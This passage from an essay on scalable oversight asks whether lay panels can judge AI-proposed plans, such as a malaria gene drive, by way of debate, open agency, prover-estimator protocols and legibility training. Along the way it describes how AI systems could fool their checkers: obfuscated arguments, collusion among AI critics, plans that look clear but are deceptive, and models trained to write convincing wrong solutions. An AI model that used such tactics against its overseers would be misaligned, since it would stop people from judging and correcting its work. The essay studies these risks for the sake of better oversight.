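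Wentworth and Christiano have also argued about the theory. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. Wentworth points out that this supports a much weaker claim than Christiano's, that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

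Christiano replied that if someone gave him a program he couldn't follow, he would send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. A panel could do the same with an obscure plan. Wentworth objected that this works only if the author is not trying to fool the checker, since a hostile author would look for something that seems obvious and isn't. Christiano conceded that finding a security hole in a large program is very hard. But confirming one that someone else has found is usually easy, so people could have one AI system search for flaws in another's work. Another participant pointed out that confirming every reported flaw does not establish that there are no more.

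They also disagree about the evidence. Wentworth argues that people seldom notice flaws that are too hard for them to see, so knowing of few such cases proves little. He takes the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often cannot confirm a correct objection even after a lawyer has explained it. Christiano prefers to look at cases where the truth eventually becomes known, such as contests to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries he looked at, he thought a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

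Experiments on lay people give each side some support. An opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of both good and bad research, as Wentworth would expect. Debates between AI systems raised judges' accuracy, as Christiano would expect, but only to 59 percent on questions with two possible answers.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, draws a distinction that may explain why both positions seem plausible. Some checks are bounded and take less effort than doing the work, while others are unbounded. For example, deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes a growth process takes roughly the competence needed to build the model. In the malaria plan, checking the budget is bounded, but judging whether resistance to the gene drive will keep spreading or level off is unbounded, and the whole plan may depend on that judgment.

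### Drexler's open agency

In *The Open Agency Model*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work among AI systems so that people never have to trust a single system with all of it. He contrasts this "open agency" with one powerful agent that makes its own plan for reaching a goal, possibly in secret, and carries it out. In an open agency, several AI models propose different plans on request, other models criticise and compare them, and people discard most of them. Once people have chosen a plan, separate systems carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines, and others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Large human projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, already divide the work in much this way.

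Separating the roles would not narrow the gap in knowledge between the planners and a lay panel because, as Drexler stresses, arbitrarily capable models could fill every role.

But the human judges have a smaller job. They state the goal, compare proposals with the critics' help, set limits and decide what to do as results come in. They don't have to follow how a system arrived at its plan. In later comments, Drexler argues that while developing and testing a proposal, models may communicate in ways people cannot interpret, as long as people can interpret the proposal itself. He thinks evaluators should favour plans with clear explanations that stand up under scrutiny, and consider rejecting poorly explained ones. Members of a consensus conference do something similar when they cross-examine experts without learning to do the experts' work.

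People can read a plan without understanding it. Anyone can follow an instruction to release 40,000 mosquitoes at a certain lake in March without knowing why it has to be March or what would go wrong in May. Drexler acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that other systems must be able to interpret a plan to carry it out, but that people can interpret it only with caveats.

The proposal also depends on critics that don't all fail together. Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile, because each additional participant may defect and developers can make the systems diverse. This addresses deliberate collusion reasonably well but honest error less well, since ten critics that learned from the same scientific literature could all miss the same gap in it.

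A critic commenting on *The Open Agency Model* pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts and can still be very hard to turn from their goals, so an agency will not necessarily be easy to redirect. Another reader worried that human decisions would make the arrangement too slow to compete. Someone replied that AI models trained on human preferences could do the evaluating. That would solve the speed problem, but the people whose understanding is in question would no longer make the decision.

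### What could flatten the decline

**Breaking the plan into parts.** Judges may be able to settle a large dispute by checking a small piece of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two AI systems arguing over a long piece of code. The argument narrows from the whole program to one function, then to one step, and finally to the version of a software library in use, which a person can look up. A dispute over the malaria plan might likewise come down to how many resistant mosquitoes a laboratory counted.

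The method fails if a dishonest system splits an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even when everyone knows there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. In their new protocol, one system breaks the argument into claims and a second gives each claim a probability. The first must then show that a particular probability is too high or too low. If it cannot, the second system wins, so an argument no longer succeeds just because nobody can find its flaw.

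But the protocol also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions depend on small differences in the probabilities. Suppose the malaria plan works only if 50 independent steps all succeed. The plan has a 61 percent chance of working if each step has a 99 percent chance, and only a 36 percent chance if each step has a 98 percent chance. The verdict on the plan therefore depends on the difference between 98 and 99 percent, even though hardly anyone could tell them apart for a single step.

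A similar condition limits random checks. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies computations that draw on many outside answers, such as human judgments. No efficient method can check all such computations. But if errors in up to 5 percent of the answers cannot make the result false, then a false result means that more than 5 percent of the answers are wrong, and 60 random checks will catch at least one of those errors about 95 percent of the time. If a single false claim among 1,000 could ruin the plan, 60 checks would miss it 94 percent of the time.

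In a test of their protocol, Guan and colleagues needed about 76 answers to check computations that used as many as 67 million. The answers came from a small image classifier, not from people. Unlike ordinary debate, the method doesn't assume that one of the AI systems is truthful, but the checker must be able to reset the system to an earlier state, and the system can't keep any memory elsewhere. A panel could apply the underlying idea by asking for plans with overlapping safeguards, so that no single mistake makes the plan fail, though some goals may not allow this.

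The panel could ignore how the plan works and judge only its predicted outcomes: malaria falls by 90 percent, two fish species disappear, and food costs slightly more. Lay panels are best at weighing such consequences. This approach fails if the forecast is wrong, as it was on Bikini Atoll, or if it omits something nobody thought to ask about, like Wentworth's sore neck.

Panelists' standards for outcomes may also be less settled than this approach requires. Jensen and colleagues found that 25 percent of the Danish panelists would have accepted a screening programme that saved one life per 1,000 women invited when they were recruited, and 42 percent would after the video and deliberation. Panelists who knew little about overdiagnosis tended to tolerate more of it. People can judge an outcome only if they understand what it would be like, which may be difficult for one that has never happened.

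The panel could approve the fifteen-year plan in reversible stages, starting with a year on one island, and reconvene when the results of each stage are in. If the 50 necessary items divide evenly into ten stages, a panelist with an 84 percent chance of knowing each item has a 42 percent chance of knowing all five for any one stage. The chance of knowing all 50 over the ten stages is still 0.02 percent, so staging helps only if the panel notices mistakes and undoes them before the next stage.

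That is impossible for a gene drive that has already spread through a wild population. Other mistakes are discovered too late. One of Wentworth's readers lists technologies that looked good until people had used them, including hydrogenated vegetable oil. People cooked with it for decades before its harm to the heart became clear, so a one-year trial would have looked like a success.

**Rejecting plans that nobody can explain** gives developers a reason to build systems that can explain their plans, but it may exclude the best ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI observed a small version of this trade-off with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A model trained only to get the right answer became accurate but wrote solutions that people with limited time found hard to judge. Training it to convince a smaller model kept its solutions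 clear but made it less accurate, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the loss by having a second model translate finished solutions into a form that is easier to check, though this method has not yet been tested with human readers.

A clear explanation can also be false. Kirchner and colleagues trained their model to write convincing wrong solutions as well, and people became worse at spotting the errors as training went on. A panel that accepts any explanation it can follow would be vulnerable to such a system.

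How much a panel loses by insisting on an explanation it can understand depends on the alternatives. If the best plan that people can understand would prevent nine-tenths as many malaria deaths as the best plan overall, the panel loses fairly little. If the only plan it can understand is to carry on as before, insisting could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths a year.
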